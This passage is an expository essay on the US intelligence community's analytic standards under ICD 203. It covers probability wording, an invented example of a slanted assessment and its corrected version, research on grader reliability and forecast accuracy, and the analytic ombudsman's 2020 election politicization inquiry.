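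The directive defines the analysis of alternatives as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses. Under the directive, this is most important when a judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious effects. Analysts usually go wrong by settling on one explanation early and fitting later evidence to it. The standard also addresses Wolfowitz's complaint that the 1989 estimate on Iraq had focused on the most likely outcome.

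These four standards follow the list that Congress had given reviewers in 2004. The remaining five were the DNI's additions.

The first of them requires relevance, which Kendall and Gates complained was lacking. Analysts should explain the implications of their findings and add something useful about prospects, context, threats or "factors affecting opportunities for action". That phrase comes close to Davis's opportunity analysis, so the directive partly accommodates the critics of separation, though analysts still may not advocate a policy.

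Arguments should be clear and logical. The main message belongs at the top and should reflect all of a paper's judgments, and analysts should acknowledge important evidence against those judgments. The November 1967 estimate on Vietnam broke this rule by placing its most important qualification deep in the text.

When analysts publish a major judgment, they should say whether it differs from what they published before and what new information or reasoning led them to it. They should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The requirement to explain changes guards against quiet revisions, and it may be the most useful of the nine standards against pressure from above. An analyst who changes a conclusion to please someone has to invent a reason, and a colleague can check whether any new information cited exists.

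The standard on accuracy requires analysts to make the most accurate judgments that the available information allows. They should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. An office can protect its reputation by making only claims that no event could disprove. To prevent this, analysts should be precise about the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect, so that someone can check later.

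Finally, analysts should use charts, maps and images where these make a point better than text does. Readers may miss a trend described in a page of prose. However, The Cipher Brief warns that very high-quality visuals can suggest a certainty that the intelligence does not support. It criticizes the current rules for offering little guidance on this, although they are extremely detailed on how to format endnotes. ICD 203 does require the analytic content of a visual to meet the other standards, but it offers no method for showing uncertainty in a picture.

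### Probability and confidence

Kent never persuaded his colleagues to adopt a fixed vocabulary, but under ICD 203, analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms.

| Chance | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
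| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms within a paper. If they mix the two sets, they must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

The bands in ICD 203 meet at the edges, whereas Kent's left gaps, so a chance of exactly 20 percent could be either "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The ranges also differ. Kent would have described a 60 percent chance as about even, but under ICD 203 it is "likely". No term in the directive covers 0 or 100 percent. The scale also leaves out the "serious possibility" of 1951, which Kent would now have to call "likely" or "probable".

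Some of the bands are wide. "Unlikely" covers chances from about one in five to a little under even, and an official might well act differently at the two ends of that range. The directive also does not require analysts to print the percentages beside the words, so a reader who does not know the scale still has to guess what they mean.

Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, while confidence reflects how good the basis for that judgment is. Suppose an analyst has excellent sources inside an army whose officers are evenly split over whether to overthrow the president. She may see a roughly even chance of a coup and have high confidence in that judgment. A colleague with one alarming report from another country may think a coup there is very likely but have low confidence because the report could be wrong.

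If an analyst writes "we have high confidence that a coup is likely", a busy reader may think a coup is almost certain. The directive therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They must write that a coup is likely, then explain in a separate sentence how confident they are and why. The first version of the directive, in force when the Iran estimate came out in November 2007, had no such ban. The estimate's key judgment on when Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon used "with moderate confidence" and "probably" in one sentence, which would break the rule today.

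### A slanted assessment, corrected

An invented case shows how the standards work together. An American president wants to blame the government of Marenia for the crimes of the Dockers, a Marenian gang that has moved into American ports.

A gang member in American custody, who hopes for a shorter sentence, says a friend told him that Marenia's interior minister had ordered the move. But in intercepted calls, ministry officials complain about the gang and plan raids on it, and the police have killed 11 of its members in two years. Two reliable sources report that officials in two port cities take bribes to let gang members leave the country. The American agencies have good access to the interior ministry but little to the president's office. In March their analysts judged it unlikely that the government was directing the gang. The agency that interviewed the prisoner now thinks the chances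 are about even.

An analyst who wants to please the president writes this:

> Marenia is using the Dockers to attack the United States. Reporting confirms that the interior minister ordered the gang into American ports. A government this repressive would not let a gang leave without orders. We assess with high confidence that the government very likely controls the gang's operations here, and there is a serious possibility of further attacks. Deporting the gang's members is the only effective response.

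| In the draft | The breach |
|---|---|
| "Marenia is using the Dockers to attack" | Presents a judgment as a fact |
| "Reporting confirms" | Conceals that the reporting is one prisoner's secondhand story, and that he has a motive to please |
| "would not let a gang leave without orders" | Presents the assumption that holds up the argument as a fact, and ignores what follows if it is wrong |
| "high confidence that it is very likely" | Combines confidence and likelihood in one sentence, with no basis for either |
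| "a serious possibility" | Uses a term that is not on the scale |
| "the only effective response" | Advocates a policy |
| No mention of the raids | Leaves out important contrary evidence |
| No mention of the bribes | Offers no alternative explanation |
| No mention of the March paper or the other agencies' views | Hides a change of judgment and a disagreement |

A version that complies might read:

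> The Marenian government is unlikely to be directing the Dockers' activity in the United States. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because we have good access to the interior ministry but little to the president's office. In intercepted calls, ministry officials complain about the gang and plan raids on it, and police have killed 11 of its members in two years. One member in U.S. custody says that the interior minister ordered the gang into American ports, but he heard this from a friend and hopes for a shorter sentence, and no other source supports his account. We assume that any order to the gang would pass through the interior ministry. If the president's office deals with the gang directly, we could have missed it, and government direction would be more likely than we judge. Gang members are likely bribing local officials to leave the country. Two reliable sources describe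 such payments in two port cities. If bribery is the explanation, the central government is unlikely to be able to call the gang back, even under pressure. Evidence that the government was paying the gang or choosing its targets would lead us to reconsider. Our judgment has not changed since March. The prisoner's account is new, but we give it little weight. The agency that interviewed him finds him more credible and sees a roughly even chance that the government directs the gang.

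The corrected version is about three times as long and will be much less useful to the president in a speech. It also reaches the opposite conclusion, though the standards did not require it to. If an analyst honestly believed the prisoner, she could have sided with the dissenting agency and still met every standard, provided she told readers who the prisoner was and why she trusted him.

A reviewer could find the first six breaches by reading the draft, but would have to check the evidence and earlier papers to find the last three, because those depend on what the analyst left out. An analyst who was better at slanting a draft would leave things out rather than use crude phrases.

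### Who checks

Both the agencies and ODNI review papers. Each agency must run a program to evaluate its papers against the standards and report on it to ODNI every year. Agency heads must also name someone to handle analysts' concerns. ODNI supplies the rating criteria, checks that the agencies' programs are compatible with its own, and reviews papers from across the agencies on subjects it selects each year. It uses good examples and lessons from the reviews in training. An archived ODNI page, *Objectivity*, describes ODNI staff evaluating hundreds of finished papers from all the agencies and interviewing senior readers.

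These reviews cover finished papers, so a policymaker may already have acted on a bad one before anyone rates it. The reviews can still affect the next paper, especially if the ratings matter to an analyst's career. In 2022 Congress ordered each agency's head of analysis to report once on how compliance with ICD 203 counted toward pay, bonuses and promotion.

The 2004 act, which created the central reviews, required an annual written report on them to Congress. Congress reduced this to a briefing in 2019 and repealed the briefing requirement in December 2025, according to the amended U.S. Code. ODNI's own directive still provides for reporting review findings to Congress.

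The same 2025 law strengthened other checks. The official responsible for analytic integrity must now survey intelligence staff every year about objectivity, and agency heads must encourage them to take part. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes an earlier version, in which each agency would have run its own survey and sent it to the intelligence committees. Agencies could previously combine the yearly training in ICD 203 with other training, but it must now be a separate course and cover how to report bias or politicization. The DNI must also send Congress an annual report on complaints, listing every paper that someone has complained about to the ODNI ombuds or another designated official.

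Congress thus no longer has a guaranteed account of what reviewers found, but it now receives a list of analysts' complaints. The list may be more useful for detecting pressure, since reviewers choose subjects in advance and could easily miss the one paper that a director had interfered with. But it depends on analysts being willing to complain. The training and complaint-reporting requirements also expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews them.

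### What the directive leaves open

The directive is strictest about what is easiest to check. Most of the nine tradecraft standards use "should", and "must" appears only in the rules on probability terms and confidence levels. A manager can enforce those rules by searching for a few phrases, but has to know the subject to judge whether an analyst gave a rival explanation fair consideration. This difference suggests how tradecraft could become the "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise" that The Cipher Brief warns about.

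A larger gap is that the directive does little to constrain the heads of agencies. They must ensure that the papers their agencies produce and disseminate follow the standards, but the directive sets no penalty for failing to do so. It also has no rule against holding a paper back. A director who shelved the corrected assessment of Marenia would arguably violate the standard on timeliness, but would face no penalty under the directive. If he overruled his analysts and published the opposite conclusion, he would only need to present it in the proper form, and the officials reviewing it would work for the DNI.

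Leaders can also use the standards against analysts. Curlee writes that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, retracted 19 finished papers and gave objectivity as the reason, which she considers a pretext. ICD 203 has no procedure for retracting papers, so it did not require him to show which standard each one had failed.

The DNI can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Clapper signed a complete replacement in 2015, and an assistant director signed one of the later amendments. A new DNI could drop the probability scale or the duty to explain changes of judgment, but could not lawfully abolish the reviews or the questions reviewers should ask, because the 2004 act sets out both. Congress seems to have expected revisions, since its training requirement refers to ICD 203 "or successor directive".

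In *The Trump administration's bias is polluting the integrity of the intelligence community*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, former National Security Agency lawyer George Croner argues that the administration is undoing the analytic standards. His evidence is mainly firings, public accusations and a new review of an old assessment. The directive itself has not been rewritten so far, so if he is right, an administration can defeat the standards without changing their text.

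A pending bill would make ICD 203 harder to change. In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 for a measure that, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would codify the directive. Section 603 of the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would let the DNI add to the standards but not "contradict or otherwise circumvent" them. The bill would change most uses of "should" to "shall". It would require papers to include a separate section on tradecraft, covering sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes of judgment. Agencies would also have to develop measures of how well they follow the standards and use them to evaluate individual performance.

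The bill omits parts of the directive. It would require papers to provide insight on national security issues, but it leaves out the duty to address implications and opportunities for action, which was the directive's main concession to critics of separation. It also leaves out the instruction not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. For probability, it refers to the terms in ICD 203, which the DNI might still be able to change. The bill would exempt papers under 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief from the tradecraft section, so the President would not be guaranteed an explanation of how analysts reached their judgments.

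Curlee, writing two months after the committee's vote, also wants the standards in statute, but she would add a rule that Section 603 does not contain. Directors could still overrule their analysts, she writes, but "not in the dark". Any leader who recalled or substantially revised an assessment would have to give written reasons, inform the intelligence committees and preserve the dissents.

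## Whether written standards improve analysis

The bill to codify ICD 203 assumes that papers that follow the standards are better than papers that don't. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, split this assumption into three testable claims: different graders apply the standards in the same way, papers that score well are well reasoned, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They knew of no earlier experiment on any of these claims, although the directive was by then eleven years old.

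### Whether graders agree

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes how ODNI grades papers. Two graders separately score a paper on each tradecraft standard, from 0 for poor to 3 for excellent. They then agree on a joint score, which a third person reviews. Such scores are useful only if different people give the same paper similar scores (good inter-rater reliability).

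To test this, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (*Better Together*, 2019) gave 64 reports to 15 humanities postgraduates in Melbourne who had experience marking essays. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems, each of which included all the information needed to solve it. The raters trained for two hours on a lightly edited version of ODNI's scoring guide, then scored the reports over four days.

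The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. For a single rater it was 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of the variation had more to do with the rater than with the report. Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their disagreements.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Usual label |
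|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good, barely |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

They concluded that a reliable score needs at least three raters. ODNI uses three people, but the third only reviews what the first two agreed on. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) uses two. A manager who checks a draft alone is in the same position as a single rater.

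Much of the disagreement came from the standard on visual information. When the researchers dropped it, three raters agreed almost as well as six had with it included. Some of the raters' other complaints are harder to fix. One said the guide "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". The guide could also discourage analysts from explaining their probabilities. Another rater pointed out that a report could earn a "fair" by stating a probability without explaining it, while a report that tried to explain and got it wrong lost marks.

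Practice seems to help. In the 2018 experiments, 41 students in London scored reports after half an hour alone with the guide, and their agreement was only 0.29. Another 36 students first practiced in small groups for 45 minutes, and their agreement was 0.61. Their scores were also closer to those of experts, who were members of the research project and had written the reports. But the second group scored only the reports on which the first group had disagreed most, so some improvement was likely anyway. They also scored them alongside the people they had practiced with. With three raters on ten reports, the margin of error was wide enough to include no agreement at all.

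Even reliable scores might measure the wrong thing. Tim van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned both the scale's validity and its reliability, and warned that a tired or bored rater would look for superficial signs of compliance. In a 2023 paper that Riehle summarizes, he and several co-authors concluded that ODNI's ratings are not a valid measure of analytic rigor. Van Gelder also worked on the online platform that produced the reports for the Melbourne and London experiments. Most of what outsiders know about the scale therefore comes from a small group of researchers, and none of their experiments used real intelligence papers.

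Both sets of experiments also left out the standard that requires analysts to explain changes of judgment, because the invented problems had no earlier papers to compare. There is therefore no evidence on how well graders can apply this standard, which may be the most effective against pressure from above.

### How accurate forecasts are

ODNI's graders usually skip the standard on accuracy because they find it too hard to judge. Even when they do score it, a paper earns points under the scoring guide for making definite judgments, whether or not they turn out to be right.

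Agencies have tried to check their forecasts since the 1950s. Riehle describes a 1951 British review in which the Joint Intelligence Committee scored 36 assessments of communist intentions. It judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". The committee then admitted that it had completely missed the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea, failures that a review leaves out if it scores only what analysts wrote.

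The most thorough public study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and outside experts later determined what had happened.

The study measures two skills, calibration and discrimination. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast whether each of ten countries will have a coup this year, and five do. Anna gave every country a 50 percent chance. She is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events she called 50 percent likely happened, but she has no discrimination, because her forecast was the same for every country. Ben gave 70 percent to the five countries that had coups and 30 percent to the others. His discrimination is perfect, but he is underconfident,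 because everything he called 70 percent likely happened.

The Brier score combines both skills. It is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Anna scores 0.25 and Ben 0.09.

The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. They would have scored 0.240 by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Their discrimination lowered that figure by 0.182, and their imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016. Like Ben, they were underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. When the researchers moved nearly every forecast one step closer to certainty, so that 75 percent became 90, the typical calibration error fell from about 13 percentage points to under 5.

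Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the questions had been hard. Almost all the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and more than half had nearly perfect scores. Experts rated their difficulty only after the answers were known. Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew on 3,622 forecasts and found no support for easy topics as an explanation of the results. The analysts did as well on their key judgments as on the rest. Tetlock and Mellers also raised an objection that more data cannot answer. Brier scores ignore the consequences of a mistake, so an analyst who was wrong only once, about a world war, would still rank first.

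The 2014 study also covered only part of what analysts do. It left out conditional forecasts, which made up about 15 percent of the judgments in the reports and which Kendall thought policymakers needed most. It left out judgments that explained past or current events too. The worst mistakes about Iraq were about whether weapons existed in 2002, so a count of forecasts would have missed them.

None of this can show whether ICD 203 works, because the Canadian analysts were not subject to it and the researchers had no comparison group working under different rules. The study does show that an agency can measure the accuracy of its forecasts if its analysts state probabilities as numbers, which ICD 203 does not require. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy and so do not know how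 good their forecasts are.

ODNI has sometimes tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts. According to Riehle, a declassified report on fiscal year 2015 found that 87 percent of forecasts across the agencies proved accurate, but only about 56 percent of those from the Office of Naval Intelligence did. It also rated 45 percent of all judgments as unclear.

### Words and numbers

Readers can misunderstand even an accurate forecast. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took that as encouragement.

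ICD 203's probability scale could mislead readers who are used to a different one. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists several official scales. "Likely" covers chances from 60 to 90 percent on NATO's scale but stops at 80 under ICD 203, so an event with an 85 percent chance is "likely" in a NATO paper and "very likely" in an American one.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore guidelines such as a table of definitions printed with each paper. They tested alternatives, including putting the range right after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a reanalysis of their data, also describes a separate experiment in which 1,202 people read an invented assessment that used NATO's scale. Readers came significantly closer to the intended meaning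 when they saw the numbers, with or without the words, than when they saw only the words.

The readers in that experiment were members of the public recruited online. Senior officials have more practice with such papers, though Kent's experience in 1951 suggests that practice is not enough. The remedy is also easy to apply, since ODNI could require analysts to print the range beside each phrase.

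### Structured techniques

Analysis of competing hypotheses is one of the best known of the bias-reducing methods that ICD 203 calls for. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. She favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favor. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing and trusting whatever supports an existing belief.

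Iraq's aluminum tubes show how the method should work. The strength of the alloy suited both centrifuges and rockets, so it could not show which the tubes were for. The dimensions matched an Iraqi rocket exactly and suited a centrifuge poorly, so they should have counted for much more. But a table would have helped the CIA only if an analyst had entered the dimensions and honestly rated how well they fit each use.

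There is little research on whether such techniques work. Marcoci and colleagues summarize a 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart of the 12 techniques in an official handbook. He found studies of only six and credible studies of only three, one of which consistently worked.

Welton Chang, Mandel, Tetlock and a colleague also raise two theoretical objections in an article. First, a technique that cures one bias may cause the opposite one. The Canadian forecasts suggest this is a real risk, because analysts who were already underconfident would have done worse with a method that made them doubt themselves more. Second, breaking a judgment into many small steps creates more chances for error, and the errors can add up.

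Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, blame the way agencies adopted the methods. Prominent insiders recommended what seemed sensible to them, and agencies adopted it without systematic tests. Mandel and Tetlock suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that current best practices could be making analysis worse.

Such tests are possible. The intelligence agencies' research arm has paid for large forecasting tournaments, in which researchers can randomly assign people to different kinds of training, teams and accountability and see who forecasts best. Tetlock and Mellers have a stake in this approach because they led the team that won one of these tournaments. No one has tested ICD 203 in a comparable way.

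### The dispute over the reforms

The officials who ran the reforms have few doubts that the standards improved analysis. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw analysis at ODNI when it issued the directive, said in 2008 that data on thousands of papers showed "we're getting better". In 2010, Robert Cardillo, then head of analysis at DIA, reported steady improvement. John Gentry, a scholar and leading critic of the reforms, interviewed intelligence officials for a 2015 article and found that most of them approved of the standards, especially younger analysts. Common standards also let ODNI compare agencies, as it did with naval intelligence.

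However, the improvement Fingar and Cardillo described was in scores on the standards themselves. DIA analysts are encouraged to use a checklist based on the standards while they write, so their scores could rise even if their judgments got no better. A fairer test would have graders score old and new papers without knowing the dates. A 2015 survey of policymakers is some help. They rated the agencies' work favorably overall, but their views varied on sourcing, which the reforms were supposed to improve.

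Some critics think the standards changed little because good analysts already followed them. The Yugoslavia estimate of October 1990, written before the standards existed, supports this view. It predicted that the federal state would cease to exist within a year and that ethnic fighting would follow. Riehle thinks it would have scored well on most of the standards. Even so, it had almost no influence on policy, partly because it found that the United States could do little.

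Others think the standards do harm. Josh Kerbel, who had earlier argued for closer ties with policymakers, worried in 2017 that the standards had become "the be-all, end-all" of quality and left too little room for creative thinking. The Cipher Brief proposes moving the relevance standard to the top of the list, but a paper can meet that standard by adding an unnecessary paragraph on implications.

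More recent criticism is about how agencies use the standards. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, writes that ODNI collects and shares good examples from its reviews, but that the agencies do not systematically share what they learn from applying the standards. The *Government Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standard Report* (2020) found that some managers reward analysts for how much they publish, which gives analysts a reason to do the minimum on each paper.

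Betts argued in 1978 that changing the analytic system could improve intelligence only marginally. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that ICD 203 has achieved at least a marginal improvement. Their experiments do not quite support this conclusion, because they tested whether people could grade analytic papers, not whether the papers had improved. A modest benefit still seems likely, since readers can discount a source if they know how weak it is, but nobody has measured how large the benefit is.

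### Resistance to pressure

These studies all measured rigor, accuracy or clarity, and none tested how analysts behave when a leader wants a particular answer. The people who wrote the reports for the Melbourne experiment, for example, had no boss committed to a policy.

High scores are weak evidence that a paper is free of slant. DIA chooses graders from outside the division that wrote the paper. This makes them more independent, but graders who do not know the subject are less able to notice what the paper left out.

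Analysts can also meet a standard without believing it matters. Before the Iraq war, the only American intelligence official who had met the source Curveball warned the CIA that he might not be credible. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He added that, in the interest of truth, they still owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. Today's sourcing standard would have required that warning, but it could not have made anyone act on it.

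The closest thing to a measure of pressure is a survey that ODNI has run in most years since 2010, well before Congress required a survey on objectivity. In 2022, 18 percent of respondents across the agencies said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year. The question covered interference from anyone, including colleagues and editors. Among respondents who were less than satisfied with how the President's Daily Brief upheld the standards, 24 percent named pressure to reach consensus as the main problem, and 15 percent named efforts to distort or suppress analysis because of who would read it.

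ODNI's figures for naval intelligence go back further. Each year from 2010 to 2017, between 6 and 16 percent of respondents there reported attempts at distortion or suppression, with no clear downward trend. The samples were small, and no figures exist from before the directive. In 2022 only 12 people in naval intelligence reported a problem, and five of them said it mainly violated the standard of independence from political considerations. The survey also relies on people noticing the pressure, so it would miss the gradual drift that Pillar describes.

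Forecast records could provide a better test. Researchers could take a set like the Canadian one, sort the forecasts by which outcome the government wanted at the time, and check whether the errors tended to favor that outcome. They could then compare offices that followed the standards closely with offices that did not. Mandel and Barnes recorded how difficult and how important each forecast was, but not which outcome the government wanted.

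## The analytic ombudsman, 1992–2026

Most reviewers apply the written standards to finished papers. An analyst whose manager is changing her draft needs help before the paper is finished, and she can take her complaint to an analytic ombudsman. "Ombudsman" is Swedish for an official who hears citizens' grievances against the government, and recent US documents shorten it to "ombuds". An analytic ombudsman listens in confidence and may look into the complaint and recommend a remedy, but cannot order one.

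### Gates's speech and the first ombudsman

Robert Gates, whose former analysts had accused him of slanting their work, appointed the CIA's first ombudsman. After the Senate confirmed him as director, a task force asked analysts about politicization. More than half of those who answered thought people bent papers to fit a senior manager's supposed views often enough to be of concern.

On March 16, 1992, Gates gave a speech on politicization to the CIA's analysts. He treated the concern as real and announced several remedies, including an ombudsman with direct access to the director. The ombudsman could counsel analysts, arbitrate disputes, make recommendations and open inquiries on his own initiative. Gates also warned that a CIA paper was the agency's work, not one person's, so losing an argument with an editor did not necessarily mean that an analyst's work had been politicized.

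Gates's ombudsman gave analysts a way to bypass their own managers, which Kent's rule had not. But because the ombudsman worked for the director, he offered less protection against a director like Casey.

Before the Iraq war, the CIA's Middle East analysts disagreed with its counterterrorism analysts over a 2002 paper on Iraq's links to al-Qaida, and the dispute reached the ombudsman. He found no politicization, but he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Pillar considers repeated questioning a form of politicization, but the ombudsman did not count it as one unless it changed what analysts wrote.

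### The procedure under ICD 203

In the 2004 act, Congress created a similar post for analysts in the DNI's office and described its powers in almost the same words Gates had used. Through ICD 203, ODNI let analysts in every agency take concerns to this ombudsman, but most of them have to try their own agency first.

Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency believes that her division chief is softening a paper because the Pentagon won't like it. She starts with the person her agency's head has named to handle such concerns. She can go to the ODNI ombuds once she has exhausted her agency's procedures, or earlier if she believes those procedures will not keep her complaint confidential. This exception is fairly generous, because the directive does not require her to prove that she is right. The ombuds can also handle problems involving several agencies.

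The ombuds may then advise her, perhaps on how to raise the matter with her chief. If both sides are willing to talk, the ombuds can arbitrate. The ombuds can also open an inquiry and recommend changes to the paper or to how the office works.

The ombudsman handles all of this confidentially so that analysts can complain without fear of reprisal. But confidentiality does not cover significant misconduct or violations of law or ethics, and an analyst may not know in advance whether her complaint will involve them. Confidentiality is therefore least reliable for the most serious complaints. Her chief may also guess who complained if only four people in the government work on her subject.

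ICD 203 gives the ODNI ombuds no power to correct a paper, release one that a director is holding back, discipline anyone or reverse a reprisal. It does not require an agency head to accept a recommendation or even reply to one. The ombuds has no authority over policymakers. The other agencies' ombudsmen do not work for the ODNI ombuds, who only leads their professional network and issues guidance.

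Under the 2022 amendment, the ombuds must be a senior executive who holds no other job in the DNI's office and operates independently. The ombuds is the DNI's principal adviser on objectivity but reports to the deputy director for mission integration, who also runs ODNI's reviews of finished papers. Gates's ombudsman could go directly to the head of his agency.

The directive also calls for the ombuds to follow the International Ombuds Association's standards of independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Ombuds in that profession generally do not take part in formal investigations. The ODNI ombuds must combine this role with the power to open inquiries, but an analyst who wants private advice may not want an inquiry.

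### Zulauf and the 2020 election

The best-documented use of the office came in 2020, when the agencies were assessing foreign attempts to affect the presidential election. President Trump had long rejected the finding that Russia had helped him in 2016. In September his national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, said China was the most active country, though Defense One (2022) notes that he offered no details.

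Analysts who thought their work was being distorted went first to their managers, almost all without success, and then to their own agencies' ombudsmen. Three of these ombudsmen took the complaints to Barry Zulauf, who had been the ODNI ombudsman since 2018. He had already begun a review when the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Marco Rubio and Mark Warner, wrote to him on October 29 to ask for an independent one.

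Zulauf and his deputy, Christie Rapetti, held listening sessions with analysts and managers from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies, and interviewed senior officials in confidence. They collected emails and compared officials' public statements with what the agencies had written. They also had ODNI's usual graders score the election papers the office had produced between January and October. They interviewed nobody outside the intelligence agencies, which excluded the White House, Richard Grenell, who had been acting DNI until May, and those of his staff who had left with him.

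Zulauf sent the committee his findings on January 6, 2021. He traced much of the trouble to the words "influence" and "interference", which the NIC had defined for Russia in 2017 but never for China. The Russia and China analysts used the words differently. The two countries' actions looked similar to officials, but the papers described them in different terms and with different levels of confidence. The officials asked hard questions, and the agencies' leaders began changing papers to make them more consistent and sometimes more palatable. Zulauf thought some of these changes were probably justified, but the leaders often did not explain them to the analysts.

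In March 2020 the government's counterintelligence chief, William Evanina, delivered a statement on election threats, along with talking points he had not written. The drafters knew that analysts objected to the talking points but did not fully take the objections into account. Zulauf called this the most egregious attempt at politicization he found, and he could not get anyone to admit to writing the talking points.

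Analysts from across the agencies had largely agreed on early drafts of an NIC memo on election threats, but the council's chair rewrote the opening so that it began with what the agencies did not know. He told Zulauf that this was good tradecraft. Grenell then held the memo for weeks, and it went through what Zulauf said appeared to be "politically motivated editing". When the NIC published the memo in May, it no longer matched what the agencies were telling readers elsewhere.

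An August assessment had similar problems. The acting chair of the council had older language on the threat restored, and the new DNI, John Ratcliffe, insisted on adding material about China that he knew analysts disputed. Analysts considered the result an outrageous misrepresentation of their work. Ratcliffe told Zulauf that he had followed the intelligence, and that a senior leader does not politicize a paper by asking questions about it.

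Zulauf also found politicization by analysts. Those who worked on China seemed reluctant to see their work go forward because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies and did not want to support them. This would violate the standard of independence from political considerations as clearly as Grenell's editing would.

Two national intelligence officers thought the majority was understating China's activities, and in October they wrote a memo setting out the alternative view. CIA managers pressed their colleagues on the council to withdraw support for it. Some of those colleagues were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return. The council published the memo anyway, but the episode shows how an analyst's home agency can use its power over his career to defend its own position.

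ODNI's graders found no lack of objectivity in any of the election papers. A paper that opens by listing gaps in the evidence can score well on uncertainty. The graders could not tell from the text that the chair had moved the gaps to the top or that Grenell had held the paper for weeks. Zulauf had expected the grading to miss this, and looked for politicization in how people had drafted, edited and delayed the papers. His inquiry is the clearest evidence so far that an ombudsman can find pressure that a review of finished papers will miss.

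### Ratcliffe's response and the objections

Zulauf later described a meeting where, with Rapetti present, he told Ratcliffe that Ratcliffe and other leaders had violated the law and the directives. Zulauf carried a signed resignation letter in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe let the report go to the Senate unchanged and accepted its recommendations. These included putting instructions on election papers in writing, banning private intimidation of dissenters, and having Russia and China analysts spend time in each other's offices. The next DNI, Avril Haines, also accepted the findings, and her office added lessons on politicization to its course for new analysts.

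But Ratcliffe did not accept the analysts' view of China. In December, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Spy Chief Stirs Dispute Over China Election-Meddling Views* (2020), he had considered delaying the agencies' postelection report to Congress because he wanted it to give China more prominence. On January 7, the day after Zulauf reported, he issued his own memorandum. The Washington Times (2021) quotes his complaint of "undue pressure" on analysts who had offered an alternative view of China. Zulauf's findings supported that complaint, but he also included Ratcliffe among the leaders at fault.

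The final assessment, which ODNI declassified as *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), kept the majority's judgment that China had not tried to change the result. The national intelligence officer for cyber dissented, writing that China had taken at least some steps to undermine Trump's reelection. A note refers readers to Ratcliffe's memorandum. Readers could therefore distinguish the majority view, the dissent and the DNI's own opinion. Much of the trouble earlier in the year had come from officials presenting their own views as the agencies'.

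Commentators used Zulauf's findings selectively. The Washington Examiner blamed the analysts in its headline, *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*. In *Depoliticizing Intelligence* (The National Interest), Pillar cited the same findings against Grenell and Ratcliffe, whom he described as loyalists put in place to impede such work.

Zulauf's evidence about Grenell and Ratcliffe is stronger than his evidence about the China analysts' motives. He had emails documenting the delay to the May memo, and several officials confirmed Ratcliffe's role in August. However, he condemned Grenell's editing without having heard Grenell's explanation. In the unclassified report, he only paraphrased the China analysts' attitude, and did not say how many of them shared it or name a paper that it changed. They may also have hesitated because they defined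 interference more strictly, a difference that Zulauf considered a source of the dispute. He offered the committee classified details that could settle the point.

The inquiry also came too late to give anyone a better paper before the election, which had taken place two months earlier. Ratcliffe had only two weeks left in office. Zulauf could still help correct the record and change the training of future analysts.

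### Central Command and the inspector general

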